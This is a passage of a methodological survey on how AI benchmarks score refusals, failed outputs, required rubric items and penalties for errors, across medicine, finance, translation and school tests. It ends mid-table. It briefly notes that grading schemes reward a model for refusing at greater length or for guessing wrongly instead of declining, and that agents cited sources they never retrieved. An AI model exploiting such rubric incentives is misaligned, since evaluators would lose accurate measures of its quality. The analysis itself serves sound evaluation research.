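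Gulaya (2026), in *Beyond Recall*, tested whether a document about how a person reasons helps a language model predict what that person did. The people were 14 authors of old autobiographies, among them Saint Augustine and the Jamaican writer Mary Seacole. Gulaya held back half of each book and had a language model write 39 questions about it. Five language models, one of which had also written the questions, then graded each answer against the passage that gave the real outcome. Their only guidance was a few words for each score, which amount to this:

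| Score | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 5 | A correct prediction of what exactly happened |
| 4 | A prediction that is right only in broad terms |
| 3 | An answer in the "right domain" that gets the outcome wrong |
| 2 | An incorrect prediction |
| 1 | A refusal, or an answer that is "off-base" |

Gulaya later searched the answers for phrases such as "I cannot confirm" and found 192 refusals about the nine authors the model had the least information about. Their average score was 1.27. Most (82.8 percent) averaged between 1.0 and 1.5 across the five graders, but 18 (9.4 percent) averaged 2.0 or more, and 6 (3.1 percent) averaged 3.0 or more. These higher averages are unlikely to be slips by one grader, because an average of 2.0 requires at least two of the five graders to score above 1, and an average of 3.0 requires at least three.

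This can happen because a refusal can match more than one anchor. Suppose an answer declines to predict what Seacole did but lists several true facts about how she dealt with officials. The refusal earns a 1, but the answer is also in the "right domain", which is half of the anchor for 3. The prompt has no rule for such cases and accepts only a single digit. One refusal about Seacole received an average score of 2.80.

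The graders differed in how strictly they scored refusals, with averages of 1.14 from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.17 from GPT-5.4, 1.29 from Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.34 from GPT-4o and 1.41 from Claude Opus 4.6. Scores also depended on which model wrote the refusal. In a wider search with 27 phrases, Haiku refused 7.5 percent of the time, and 14.3 percent of its refusals averaged 2.0 or more. Sonnet refused 21.2 percent of the time, and 26.3 percent of its refusals scored that high. Gulaya attributes this to Sonnet's tendency to describe plausible behaviour before it declines, which the graders reward. A model can therefore raise its quality score by refusing at greater length.

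Gulaya argues that these errors make the study's main result conservative. Answers written with the document and a list of facts scored 0.89 points higher on average than answers written without any context. Refusals were more common without context, so overrating them makes the improvement look smaller than it was. The errors do have this effect, but it is small. By Gulaya's broadest count, 41.2 percent of answers without context were hedged. Even if all of those were refusals averaging 1.27, lowering each to 1 would reduce the average by only 0.11.

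A larger effect may run the other way. The scale gives a wrong prediction 2 and an honest refusal 1, so a model gains a point by guessing wrongly instead of declining. With the right document, the share of hedged answers fell to 0.4 percent. If every hedged answer that disappeared had been a refusal scored 1 and had become a wrong prediction scored 2, the average would have risen by 0.41 with no additional correct predictions. This is an extreme case, and some answers did become correct, but the average alone cannot show how much of the improvement came from better predictions. Gulaya proposes scoring refusal as a separate dimension, which would make this visible.

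### A zero that rejects the whole output

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) describes a management consulting benchmark that rejects an output, and sets its total to 0, if it scores 0 on any of five criteria. Three AI research agents were each given 70 tasks, and a former consultant scored each output from 0 to 3 on data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, execution and format. Each output also went through about 15 yes/no checks. Otherwise, the total is the average of the percentage of checks passed and the percentage of available rubric points earned.

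The veto has a large effect on two of the agents. The last two rows here follow from the published totals.

| | o3-deep-research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with at least one 0 | 7 of 70 (10.0%) | 21 of 70 (30.0%) | 29 of 70 (41.4%) |
| Average total with the veto | 61.4 | 52.6 | 38.5 |
| Average total without the veto | 61.5 | 57.2 | 50.2 |
| Average total of outputs with no 0 | 68.3 | 75.1 | 65.8 |
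| Zeros per rejected output | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The agent o3 leads because it fails least often. Among outputs that were not vetoed, Gemini does best, although that comparison covers different tasks for each agent.

The rejected outputs also differ greatly in kind. All seven of o3's rejected outputs got 0 on all five criteria, and without the veto they would have averaged less than one point out of 100. Asthana and colleagues interpret o3's even spread of zeros as a sign that it fails proportionally, without a catastrophe on any one criterion, but the scores are better explained by seven outputs with nothing of value. Claude's 29 rejected outputs would have averaged about 28 points. At most five of them got 0 on everything, and 22 got 0 for data integrity, the score given when data is fabricated or seriously misstated. A report with invented figures may well deserve rejection, but the developer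 of an agent that writes one has a different problem from the developer of an agent that produces nothing usable.

Complete failures, which score 0 on every criterion, also raise the correlations between criteria, regardless of what those criteria measure in ordinary reports. The five criteria had an average correlation of 0.60, and Asthana and colleagues infer that they probably measure two or three qualities instead of five.

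A second expert reviewed every set of scores and had to raise any 0 if the first expert's written justification described work worth a 1. For example, "multiple factual errors" is a 1 for data integrity, while a 0 requires fabricated data or complete disregard of the sources. One stated purpose was to keep outputs from being "rejected for the wrong reason". The reviewer had to let the 0 stand if the first expert had found fabricated data or fundamental calculation errors.

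The instruction suggests that some experts used 0 as the ordinary bottom of a four-point scale, while the benchmark's designers meant it as a veto. Confusing 0 with 1 affects the total far more than confusing any other neighbouring scores. Suppose an output passes 60 percent of the checks and gets a 2 on four criteria and a 0 on the fifth. Its total is 0, but changing the 0 to a 1 would raise it to 60. Any other one-point change on a criterion moves the total by 3.3 points. A separate yes/no question, such as whether the report contains invented data, would let an expert give the lowest quality score without also deciding whether to reject the output.

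Most of the failed outputs did not trigger the veto. To be accepted, an output also needed a rubric average of at least 2.5 and had to pass at least 80 percent of the checks. Of the 210 outputs, 57 had a zero, 124 had no zero but missed one of the other thresholds, and 29 passed. Asthana and colleagues report no kappa because only one expert scored each output, and the second only judged whether those scores were defensible. They plan a study in which two experts score the same outputs independently. They should report agreement on the boundary between 0 and 1 separately, since an overall kappa would treat a disagreement there like any other.

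### Codes for essays that markers cannot score

School examiners face the same problem. ETS's *Hand Scoring Condition Codes*, a guide for people who mark written answers in California's school tests, lists five codes to use in place of a score. "Blank" means the pupil wrote nothing. "Insufficient" covers random keystrokes, profanity and replies such as "I like pizza!" to a question about helicopters. "Nonscorable language" is for answers in a language the test does not accept. An "off topic" essay is usually substantial but has nothing to do with the task, like the proposal about office air filters. An "off purpose" essay has the right topic but is the wrong kind of text, as if an AI system asked for a study of water filters had written a poem about them.

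Two of these rules are useful for AI rubrics. Markers still score an off-purpose essay for conventions (spelling and grammar), because they can judge these whatever the pupil was trying to write. An output can therefore be invalid for some scoring items and valid for others. The language rule depends on what the test measures, so an answer in Spanish is acceptable in mathematics but not in English, where writing English is part of the skill being tested.

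Each code counts as a score of zero. In the interim tests, which pupils take during the school year, the code appears only in the marking system. The testing organisation can therefore tell a blank page from an answer that earned zero on its merits, but a teacher who sees only the pupil's results cannot.

The national school test in the United States, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), treats blank answers differently depending on where they occur. NCES's *Treatment of Missing Responses in NAEP* (2008) sets out the rules:

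- In the writing test, a blank or off-task essay counts as if nobody had given the pupil the task.
- In most other tests, a written answer that a pupil skips before reaching later questions goes into the lowest category.
- Blanks at the end of a section usually count as questions that the pupil did not reach, and the analysis ignores them.
- If the last question needs a long answer, a blank goes into the lowest category unless the pupil also left the question before it blank.

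These rules rely on an imperfect inference about why an answer is missing. A pupil who ran out of time gave no evidence of whether they could answer the last question, whereas one who skipped a question and continued probably could not answer it. NCES cites research by Mislevy and Wu, who found that ignoring unreached questions slightly biases the estimates when faster pupils are also more able. People evaluating AI often have better information, because they can check a log to see whether an agent timed out, hit a length limit or declined the task.

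NAEP also publishes how often answers are missing. NCES's *Summary Item Response Rates, Reading Combined National and State Assessment* (2024) reports that in the 2022 test for nine- and ten-year-olds, an average of 10.07 percent of pupils gave no answer to written questions with partial credit. The highest rate for a single question was 23.40 percent. On average, 0.87 percent of answers were off-task. For the eighth grade, four years older, the averages were 5.77 percent missing and 0.76 percent off-task. When a tenth of answers are missing, counting them as zero instead of leaving them out lowers the average score by a tenth, so readers need the missing rate to interpret the result. The table does not separate questions pupils skipped from those they did not reach.

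### The non-translation category

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark every error in a translation and classify it by type and severity. A minor error carried a penalty of 1 point (0.1 for minor punctuation) and a major error 5. Some segments, typically a sentence each, were too garbled for anyone to pick out individual errors. After a trial run showed that they needed a separate label for these, the researchers added "non-translation", which covers the whole segment and carries a penalty of 25 points.

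The annotator guidelines in *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) use the same label for text unrelated to the source. Annotators who choose it mark no other errors in the segment. In the 2021 study, annotators could mark at most five errors in any segment, so the maximum penalty for a real translation was also 25 points, for five major errors. A failed translation and the worst possible real translation therefore had the same score but different labels.

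Because non-translation has its own label, readers can calculate the failure rate by dividing the average points lost to it by 25. For English to German, the published averages imply 99 non-translation labels in 29,778 ratings of machine output, or about one in 300. The two ordinary human translations received one such label in 8,508 ratings. Freitag and colleagues report that machines lost about 28 times as many points per rating to non-translation as humans, but that ratio depends on a single rating of a human translation. For Chinese to English, where the human translations received three such labels in 12,000 ratings, the ratio was 3.9.

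Even rare failures can affect a comparison when each one carries such a large penalty. In English to German, the system eTranslation lost 0.085 more points per segment than OPPO. About a third of that gap came from non-translations. eTranslation had 16 and OPPO had 11, each out of more than 4,000 ratings.

The category was still in use in 2024. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) lists it among the errors that annotators found that year at WMT, the annual machine translation conference, in translations from English to German and from Japanese to Chinese. Under the scoring rules of WMT25 (2025), an untranslated segment gets a fixed −25, but the points deducted for other errors are no longer limited. A translation with six major errors therefore gets −30 and ranks below an untranslated segment. Segments had grown to about 100 words or more, so six major errors are easier to reach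 than in a single sentence. Some readers would prefer no translation to a badly misleading one, but this rule makes the order depend on segment length, which has little to do with what readers prefer.

Most recent WMT evaluations use a different method, error span annotation, which has no category for failures. Annotators highlight each error, mark it as minor or major, and then score the segment from 0 to 100. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) used this method for 14 of their 16 language pairs in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the published data for 2026 follow the same pattern, with the error-type field empty for all 561,481 highlighted errors.

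An analyst who looked for failed outputs among the scores near 0 would also find translations that are just very bad. In 2025, even the best system for translating English to Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, averaged only 11.5 out of 100.

Searching the text afterwards is also unreliable. Kocmi and colleagues found outputs that consisted of the word "FAILED" and others that copied the English source. They also ran language-identification software on every system's output and flagged a system if more than 10 percent of its translations into a language seemed to be in the wrong one. They flagged 13 systems for Serbian in Latin script, mainly because the software misidentified Serbian as closely related languages such as Croatian. When they converted the same texts to Cyrillic, the software identified them as Serbian. The flags for Marathi were more often correct, and some outputs were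 mostly in Hindi. An annotator who reads the language could have resolved each of these cases by ticking a box.

Instructions for model graders that use this method cover some failures. The template in *North Small Translate* (2026) counts a translation in the wrong language as one error that covers the entire text. The prompt in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) treats added remarks such as "Here is the translation" as a major error. That puts a harmless opening line in the same class as a serious mistranslation, although software could delete the line before scoring.

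### Refusals in an index of several tests

Refusals are harder to handle in an index, because every model needs a score on every test. The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines LMCA with tests of logical consistency and decision theory. When Claude Fable 5 refused a question, Cooper and colleagues used Claude Opus 5's answer instead. The older model GPT-4 refused to fully answer 18 percent of the consistency items, and they marked its result as based on partial data.

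The choice can change a model's score considerably. Suppose a model averages 60 on the questions it answers and refuses 10 percent of them, and a substitute model averages 75 on the refused questions. The model scores 60 if the evaluator leaves out the refusals, 54 if each counts as zero, and 61.5 if the substitute's answers count, so in the last case refusing raises the score. Refusals could also have raised Fable 5's score, since Opus 5 had the highest score on the whole index, but this depends on which questions Fable 5 refused. The announcement gives the refusal rate for GPT-4 but not for Fable 5, so readers can't remove the effect of the substitution from Fable 5's score.

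The substitute is reasonable because the index is meant to measure how well models reason, and a refusal may only show that a question triggered a safety filter. Counting refusals as zero would mix reasoning ability with filtering. The substituted score could also suit someone who would pass any refused question to Opus 5 anyway. But it describes the pair of models, and a developer would see no penalty in the score if Fable 5 began to refuse more often.

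Counting GPT-4's refused items as zero instead of leaving them out would lower its index total by at most $0.20 \times 0.18 \times 100 = 3.6$ points, because the consistency test has a weight of 20 percent. If GPT-4 scored 50 on the remaining items, the drop would be 1.8 points. A zero on this index stands for random guessing, so counting refusals as zero would score them the same as random guesses.

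In LMCA, models rate critiques from 0 to 1, so counting a refusal as zero could also mean entering a rating of 0 for the critique. The model would then appear to have called the critique worthless. Because many critiques in the dataset are worthless, it would get credit for judgements it never made. To penalise refusals without this side effect, the evaluator would have to calculate the score on the answered items and then reduce it by a published rule.

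### Practices compared

The last column of the table shows whether someone who has only the published scores and labels can work out how often outputs failed.

| Evaluation | Label for a failed output | Effect on the score | Can readers recover the failure rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulaya | None; refusals share score 1 with "off-base" answers | Usually 1, sometimes 2 or more out of 5 | No, only by searching the answers for typical phrases |
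| Asthana and colleagues | A 0 on any of five criteria | The total becomes 0 and the output is rejected | Only mixed with fabricated data and other serious faults |
| California school tests (ETS) | Five codes, such as "blank" and "off topic" | Zero, except that off-purpose essays keep a score for conventions | Not from interim results; the marking system keeps the codes |
| NAEP school tests (NCES) | Omitted, not reached or off-task | Left out or placed in the lowest category, depending on the test and the question's position | Yes, from published response rates |
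| Freitag and colleagues | Non-translation | 25 points lost, the same as five major errors | Yes |
| WMT25, two language pairs | Untranslated segment | Fixed at −25, while other segments can score lower | Yes, if the data keep the error type |
| WMT 2026 (*In the Blind*) | None | Whatever the annotator gives from 0 to 100 | No |
| Conceptual Reasoning Index, Fable 5 (Cooper and colleagues) | None in the score | Opus 5's answer replaces the refusal | No |
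| Conceptual Reasoning Index, GPT-4 (Cooper and colleagues) | "Partial data" | Score based on incomplete answers | Yes, 18% of consistency items |

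## How published benchmarks weight required elements and errors

Published benchmarks differ widely in how much they deduct for a missing required element or a dangerous error, from a small amount that other items can offset to the whole score.

### Signed points in medicine, finance and law

HealthBench set the pattern for many later benchmarks. Its rubrics, written by 262 physicians, contain 48,562 items for 5,000 health conversations, and each item is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes an item that adds 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another that deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. About 30 percent of the items in the conversations studied in that paper describe faults.

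An answer's score is its total points divided by the positive points available, and it can be negative. The evaluator averages these scores, including negative ones, over all conversations and raises the average to zero if it is negative. No single item can fail an answer, so merits can always offset errors. If a rubric has 40 positive points, an answer that earns all of them but loses 8 for recommending a double dose scores 80 percent.

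The total score also mixes errors with omissions. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench's rubrics to grade the AI summaries that Google showed above its search results in September 2026. The summaries earned 38.2 percent of the available points, with 54.2 percent on accuracy and 21.6 percent on completeness, so much of the shortfall came from missing content. But where physicians had written an item for a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2 percent of the summaries contained such a claim. Readers need this error rate as well as the total, because a brief, safe answer can get the same total as a thorough, dangerous one.

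HealthBench's usual grader is GPT-4.1. The benchmark's developers measure agreement with macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies the items an answer meets and the items it does not. Random verdicts in the right proportions would score 0.5, and perfect agreement scores 1. On 3,000 examples graded by physicians, Agnoli and colleagues found a macro-F1 of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians, compared with 0.681 between physicians. GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, although their agreement with each other is modest.

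*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of 29,511 cases. They marked items as met 77 percent of the time, and two physicians guessing at that rate would disagree in about 35 percent of cases. Comparing the two disagreement rates gives a kappa of only about 0.36. Disagreement was lowest for hedging (19.2 percent) and higher for emergency referrals (25.8 percent) and seeking context (30.0 percent). These verdicts cover 34 items that recur across conversations, so they are weak evidence of how physicians would apply the many thousands of items each written for a single conversation.

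Two subsets of HealthBench measure different things with the same formula. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes a Consensus subset of 3,671 examples, each with at least one positive item that physicians agreed on, and a Hard subset of 1,000 examples on which models often scored near zero. Those low scores came from 2025 models and are out of date.

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, applied the same formula to finance and law. They recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks with 19,356 items. An expert first chooses one of six levels for an item and then a number within that level:

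| Level | Points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | 8 to 10 | The answer is inadequate without it |
| Important | 4 to 7 | Adds depth or accuracy, but an answer can be acceptable without it |
| Slightly important | 1 to 3 | Nice to have |
| Slightly detrimental | −1 to −3 | A minor flaw or a tangent |
| Detrimental | −4 to −7 | A significant error in an answer that is still broadly valid |
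| Critically detrimental | −8 to −10 | An error that makes the answer invalid, harmful or unethical |

The top level describes a required element, but the formula only gives it more points. Other experts later reviewed the items for accuracy, relevance and construction, but not weight, and agreed with 93.9 percent of them. Valid items don't guarantee consistent grading. When two experts graded answers to 101 tasks, their agreement (kappa) was 0.589, and the model grader o4-mini's average kappa with them was 0.603. In 2025, the best average scores were 51 percent in finance and 50 percent in law.

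Akyürek and colleagues use a second formula to compare categories of items. It adds the total possible penalty to both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so a rubric writer can phrase an item as "makes this error" or "avoids this error" without changing the score. The drawback is that a blank page gets credit for avoiding errors. On the water-filter checklist, with 14 positive points and a possible penalty of 3, it would get 3/17, or 18 percent.

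### One finance rubric under four rules

One of the rubrics that Akyürek and colleagues publish in full is for a question about a bank's liquidity ratio, which compares the assets the bank can sell quickly with the cash it would have to pay out during 30 days of stress. The user wants to keep the ratio above the legal minimum during a market shock, and asks which early warnings to set and what steps to take.

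The rubric has 17 items worth 124 points, with no penalties. Four items labelled "critically important" are worth 10 points each: the ratio's formula, a definition of the point of failure, at least three numerical warning triggers, and a list of four steps to take. The other 13 are worth between 3 and 9 points each.

Answers P and Q are invented examples. Answer P is a thorough plan that omits the formula, a list of assumptions (7 points) and a charge on trades that worsen liquidity (3 points). Answer Q meets all four critical items but only five of the others, worth 36 points.

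| Scoring rule | Answer P | Answer Q |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 104 of 124 (84%) | 76 of 124 (61%) |
| Equal weights | 14 of 17 (82%) | 9 of 17 (53%) |
| Zero if any item labelled "critically important" is missing | 0% | 61% |
| Zero if any item worth at least 8 points is missing | 0% | 0% |

Equal weights hardly affect P, whereas a gate reverses the order. The last two rows differ because the rubric labels two items "important" but gives them 9 and 8 points, which its scale reserves for critical items. Answer Q lacks the 9-point item, an explanation that the triggers come from working backwards from the point of failure. The mismatch doesn't affect a weighted sum, but anyone adding a gate would first have to decide whether the label or the points define a required element.

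*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* proposes two figures that show how little a required element may count. The first is the highest score an answer can get after failing one core item, which here is 114 of 124 points, or 92 percent. The second is the core items' share of all points, which here is 32 percent, so an answer could omit all four required elements and still score 68 percent.

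A gate would not necessarily be better, because the user already works with the liquidity ratio and could still use a plan that omits its formula. Before turning a 10-point item into a gate, the author should ask other experts whether they would reject an otherwise good answer for lacking that item.

### Mandatory items and half credit

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, separate mandatory from optional items. Their benchmark has 101 research questions, on subjects from business planning to history, and 2,593 items with weights from −5 to 5. Items weighted 4, 5, −4 or −5 are mandatory. The rubric writers had strong technical backgrounds and chose subjects they were familiar with, so not every rubric comes from a specialist.

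A grader can give half credit when an answer partly meets an item. The same rule applies to errors, so an answer that partly commits a 4-point error loses 2 points. Sharma and colleagues also tried a stricter version that counts "partly" as "not". This makes credit harder to earn, but it also excuses partial errors, because an answer that partly commits the 4-point error now loses no points. A rubric author who wants to be strict about both has to count partial merits as absent and partial errors as present.

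Removing half credit raised the macro-F1 between model graders and humans from 0.53–0.57 to 0.72–0.76. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity. Some of this rise comes simply from having fewer options, because random verdicts would score 0.33 with three options and 0.5 with two. As a share of the distance from chance to perfect agreement, the score rose from roughly a third to a half. Including short examples in each item also helped slightly. Having a language model rewrite and expand the items lowered the two-option score to 0.51–0.56, and rewriting similarly hurt some of RAND's results.

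The evidence is less clear on whether agents more often miss mandatory or optional items. Sharma and colleagues report higher failure rates for mandatory items in most categories. The exception is implicit requirements, which are points a well-informed reader would expect although the question does not mention them. In that category, optional items account for most failures. But Sharma and colleagues also write that agents get moderate scores by meeting mandatory items and missing optional ones, which does not fit the higher failure rates for mandatory items. Their category figures are also shares of all failures in a task, so a category with many items can have a high figure even if agents rarely fail any one of them.

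Separating mandatory from optional items is still useful. Sharma and colleagues point out that a score of 60 percent could mean that a report lacks core content or only that it lacks polish. Publishing a separate score for each group of items would distinguish these cases without a gate.

### Errors that outweigh a correct answer

Gumus uses larger penalties in EvidenceAgentBench, where AI agents search the medical literature to answer questions about treatments. The reference answers come from 65 comparisons in recent Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical evidence. Gumus drafted the rubrics alone, and a physician review is under way.

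| Merit | Points | Fault | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct direction of the effect | 3 | Source invented or never retrieved | −6 |
| Correct size of the effect | 2 | Irrelevant source cited as support | −4 |
| Certainty of the evidence (three items) | up to 4 | Overstated certainty | −3 |
| At least two relevant sources | 2 | Advice for a specific patient, or outside the question | −3 |
| Harms or a second outcome | 1 | Refusal of a harmless question | −2 |

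Gumus divides the total by the question's maximum of 10 to 12 points. The deduction for one invented source is larger than the points for a correct direction and size combined. It lowers an otherwise perfect answer to between 40 and 50 percent, below Gumus's 60 percent pass mark, so any answer with an invented source fails. An irrelevant source leaves an otherwise perfect answer at 60 to 67 percent, which passes, but losing one more point makes it fail.

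Gumus cites HealthBench as the source for raising each negative score to zero before averaging. Akyürek and colleagues also follow HealthBench, but they apply the cut-off only to the final average.

Before using the rubric, Gumus had the model grader apply every item to an empty answer. None should have applied, but the grader marked the refusal penalty as met for 14 of 30 questions because it treated silence as a refusal. Gumus reworded the item to require an explicit refusal, and all 745 items then passed the check. The check takes very little effort and would suit almost any checklist, but it does not cover unfinished output. The grader still applied the reworded penalty to nine attempts that had run out of messages, because it mistook their last unfinished line for an evasion.

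In *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a language-model agent generates rubrics from a lung cancer guideline and the studies behind it. The agent sorts positive items into must-have, should-have and nice-to-have tiers, and faults into four levels of harm. Irrelevant remarks, near misses and inferior recommendations carry increasing penalties. A critical error, such as recommending a drug that the patient must not take, sets the whole score to zero.

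Only seven of the preview set's 92 questions are at the most difficult level, which requires reasoning from incomplete evidence. On those seven, the 2025 model Claude Opus 4 triggered 25 percent of the critical-error items, or about four of 16. No question has more than three such items, so the rule would have cancelled between two and four of the seven answers. A single mistaken verdict could therefore change the average considerably.

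Chen and colleagues also instruct graders to fault an answer that endorses an unsafe recommendation or merely "fails to refute" one, so the verdict can depend on an omission. That makes sense if the user has suggested a dangerous drug, since silence could pass for approval. If the user has made no such suggestion, a reader would need to know which omissions count. The automatic grading matched the consensus of five senior clinicians on 90 percent of items, with a kappa of 0.77, but agreement on critical errors should be reported separately because each of those verdicts can cancel a score.

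### Ten items out of thirty

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, use no weights. Each of their 2,500 Chinese medical cases has exactly 30 yes/no items. An answer that meets fewer than 10 gets nothing. From there the score rises in equal steps, so an answer that meets $s$ items gets

$$\frac{\max(0,\ s-9)}{21}.$$

Nine items earn 0 percent, ten earn 4.8, fifteen earn 28.6 and thirty earn 100. The threshold applies to the count of items, so an answer could omit an urgent warning and still pass on ten others. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights do not reflect how serious an error is, and they leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

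Zheng and colleagues set the threshold by having physicians write answers to 285 cases and having other physicians grade them. The answers met an average of 10.19 items, which the team rounded to 10. But the median was 9, so at least half of the physicians' answers would score zero. The eleven models met 40 to 52 percent of the items, compared with the physicians' 34 percent, even though the models' grader was stricter than physicians tend to be. Physicians probably scored lower because they write less down. The benchmark therefore measures how much relevant content an answer states explicitly, which is different from clinical skill.

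Zheng and colleagues emphasise that scores under the threshold rule are 19 to 22 points lower than the plain share of items met. Most of that gap follows from the formula. A model that met exactly 15 items in every case would score 50 percent on the plain share and 28.6 percent under the threshold rule, even though no answer fell below the threshold.

Across the six benchmarks, a missing required element costs far less than the word "required" implies, and the cost of an error varies from nothing to everything:

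| Benchmark | Cost of one missing required element | Cost of the worst single error |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | The item's points, at most 10 | At most 10 points |
| PRBench (Akyürek and colleagues) | 8 to 10 points | 8 to 10 points |
| ResearchRubrics (Sharma and colleagues) | 4 or 5 points, or half if partly present | 4 or 5 points |
| EvidenceAgentBench (Gumus) | At most 3 of 10 to 12 points | 6 of 10 to 12 points |
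| GAPS (Chen and colleagues) | The weight of a must-have item | The whole score |
| ClinConsensus (Zheng and colleagues) | One item of 30, or the whole score if fewer than 10 remain | No penalties |

### Where the weights come from

Most authors ask experts how important each item is. When experts choose a level of importance before a number, as in PRBench, the numbers have a shared meaning, although the finance rubric shows that experts can still ignore the band of numbers for each level. *MBABench-2.0* converts four levels of importance into base weights. If an item does not apply to a task, its weight is divided among the other items in its category. The final weights range from 0.08 percent of the total for the correct file extension to 10.36 percent for the accuracy of the final calculation.

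Chen and colleagues criticise HealthBench because its physicians set weights without a transparent reason for ranking one item above another. They instead derive items from guidelines and penalties from potential harm. This gives a reason for including an item and for penalising a wrong dose more than a harmless slip. It doesn't determine the exact weights, because no guideline states how many optional details make up for a missing required one.

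A panel can at least test whether the weights are in the right order. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* uses the content validity ratio, which is 1 if every panel member calls an item essential, 0 if half do and −1 if nobody does. The rank correlation between these ratios and the sizes of the weights should be close to 1. A negative correlation means the rubric tends to give more points to less essential items. This method measures agreement about an item's importance, whereas the 93.9 percent figure for PRBench measures only agreement about whether the item is correct.

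Comparing items in pairs may be easier than assigning numbers. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) uses a language model to decide which of two items is more important, then turns these choices into weights using a fixed ratio, where 1 means equal weights. With each of two models making the comparisons, every tested ratio of 2 or more gave higher accuracy than equal weights on all four benchmarks, and accuracy was stable above 2. Knowing which items mattered more therefore helped, but the exact size of the difference hardly mattered, which fits Dawes's results.

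### What happens when researchers change the rule

Several teams have scored the same outputs under more than one rule, which isolates the effect of the arithmetic.

| Study | Change | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Asthana and colleagues | Yes/no checks count for 20 to 40% of the total instead of 50% | None among three agents |
| *BankerToolBench* | Equal weights instead of 1, 3, 5 and 10 | No model moved more than one place, but one left the top three |
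| Sharma and colleagues | No half credit | None among three agents |
| Zheng and colleagues | Plain share of items met instead of the threshold score | None among eleven models |
| Zheng and colleagues | Share of answers that meet at least ten items | Two pairs of neighbours changed places, which changed the top three |
| Gumus | Share of questions passed in all three attempts instead of the average score | First and second of four agents changed places |

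Rankings mostly stay the same, as they did when Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues replaced their weights with a plain count, except where scores are close. Gumus could not rank any two of the four agents by their averages, so the change of leader there is weak evidence of a real difference. The ranges are still informative. The agents' averages ranged only from 84 to 90 percent, while the share of questions they passed three times ranged from 71 to 89 percent. Someone who relies on an agent every day may care more about the second measure.

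Such tests can avoid the cost of new grading. *ReFigBench* recalculated the scores of 10,000 figures from the recorded marks, and readers can do the same for any benchmark that publishes its item verdicts.

Most of these tests scored answers by counting items and varied the weights or thresholds. Few studies seem to rescore the same answers with every item required and report whether the ranking changes. Gumus cites a test of clinical-trial documents on which models averaged 67 to 81 percent but got full marks only 5.6 to 17.2 percent of the time, but does not give the rankings by average score and by full marks.

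Full-mark rates also depend on the length of the rubric. If an answer has a 90 percent chance of meeting each item, independently of the others, it has a 66 percent chance of meeting all 4 required items, a 17 percent chance of meeting all 17 items of the finance rubric and a 4 percent chance of meeting all 30 items of a ClinConsensus case. An all-items rule is therefore more informative for a short list of required elements than for a full checklist, which most answers would fail.

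### Arguments over large penalties

Large penalties can be justified because small ones let a fluent answer make up for a dangerous error with unrelated merits. A clinician who finds an invented source may also stop trusting the rest of the answer, so the penalty can reasonably exceed the value of one item. Penalties can also distinguish between systems that all cover the basics. According to Gumus, penalties for unsupported additions account for most of the difference between the leading models on two commercial medical benchmarks.

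The same study contains the best evidence against them. Across all attempts, ten answers cited an identifier that the agent had not retrieved. Each lost 6 points and failed, and nine would otherwise have passed. But in eight of the ten, the agent had mistyped the identifier of a source it had retrieved, and only one identifier appeared to be invented. The definition was at fault because it put typing errors and fabrications in the same category. A more reliable grader would not have helped, since software had applied the penalty exactly as written.

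The penalty for irrelevant sources has a related problem. The main grader applied it to 29 answers, and 12 of them failed because of it alone. In 18 of the 29, the grader noted in its explanation that the answer had presented the source as indirect evidence or background. The rubric is ambiguous about whether that deserves a penalty, and a second grader applied the penalty far more often. This ambiguity would have mattered much less if the deduction had been 1 point.

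Of 639 answers by agents that had read the relevant Cochrane review, 15 failed, and all 15 would have passed without the two citation penalties. The failure rate of 2.3 percent therefore measures faults in citations, though a reader could easily mistake it for a rate of wrong medical conclusions.

A large penalty is easier to defend if the fault is always serious and two graders can point to the same evidence for it. Recommending a drug that the patient's record rules out meets both conditions, but faults described as "irrelevant" or "misleading" often do not. For citations, a rubric could deduct 1 point for a mistyped identifier and keep the 6-point penalty for a source that does not exist.

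## Audits of rubrics and checks against other measures of quality

Auditors examine the rubric itself, sometimes before anyone has scored an output, to look for faults such as Gumus's overly broad citation penalty. An audit can find bad wording, but researchers have to fix the rubric and regrade the same outputs to learn whether better wording would change which system ranks first. To learn whether the scores reflect quality, they have to compare them with another measure.

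### A list of rubric defects

RIFT, the Rubric Failure Taxonomy, is a list of common defects in rubrics. A team at Snorkel AI published it in April 2026 and later revised it in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*. The team collected three expert annotations for each of 85 rubrics, which came from five sources. People wrote the rubrics from two of the sources, including the benchmark by Sharma and colleagues, and language models wrote the rest.

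In the first round, the experts described whatever seemed wrong, without predefined categories. GPT-5.2 grouped their comments into candidate defects, and the experts revised the names and definitions. In three further rounds, they labelled new rubrics with the current list and noted any defects it did not cover. They stopped when new rubrics no longer revealed new kinds of defect.

The latest list has nine entries. The examples here follow the team's own illustrations.

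| Defect | Task | Faulty rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Summarise a study | 10 points if the summary is "clear and sufficiently detailed" |
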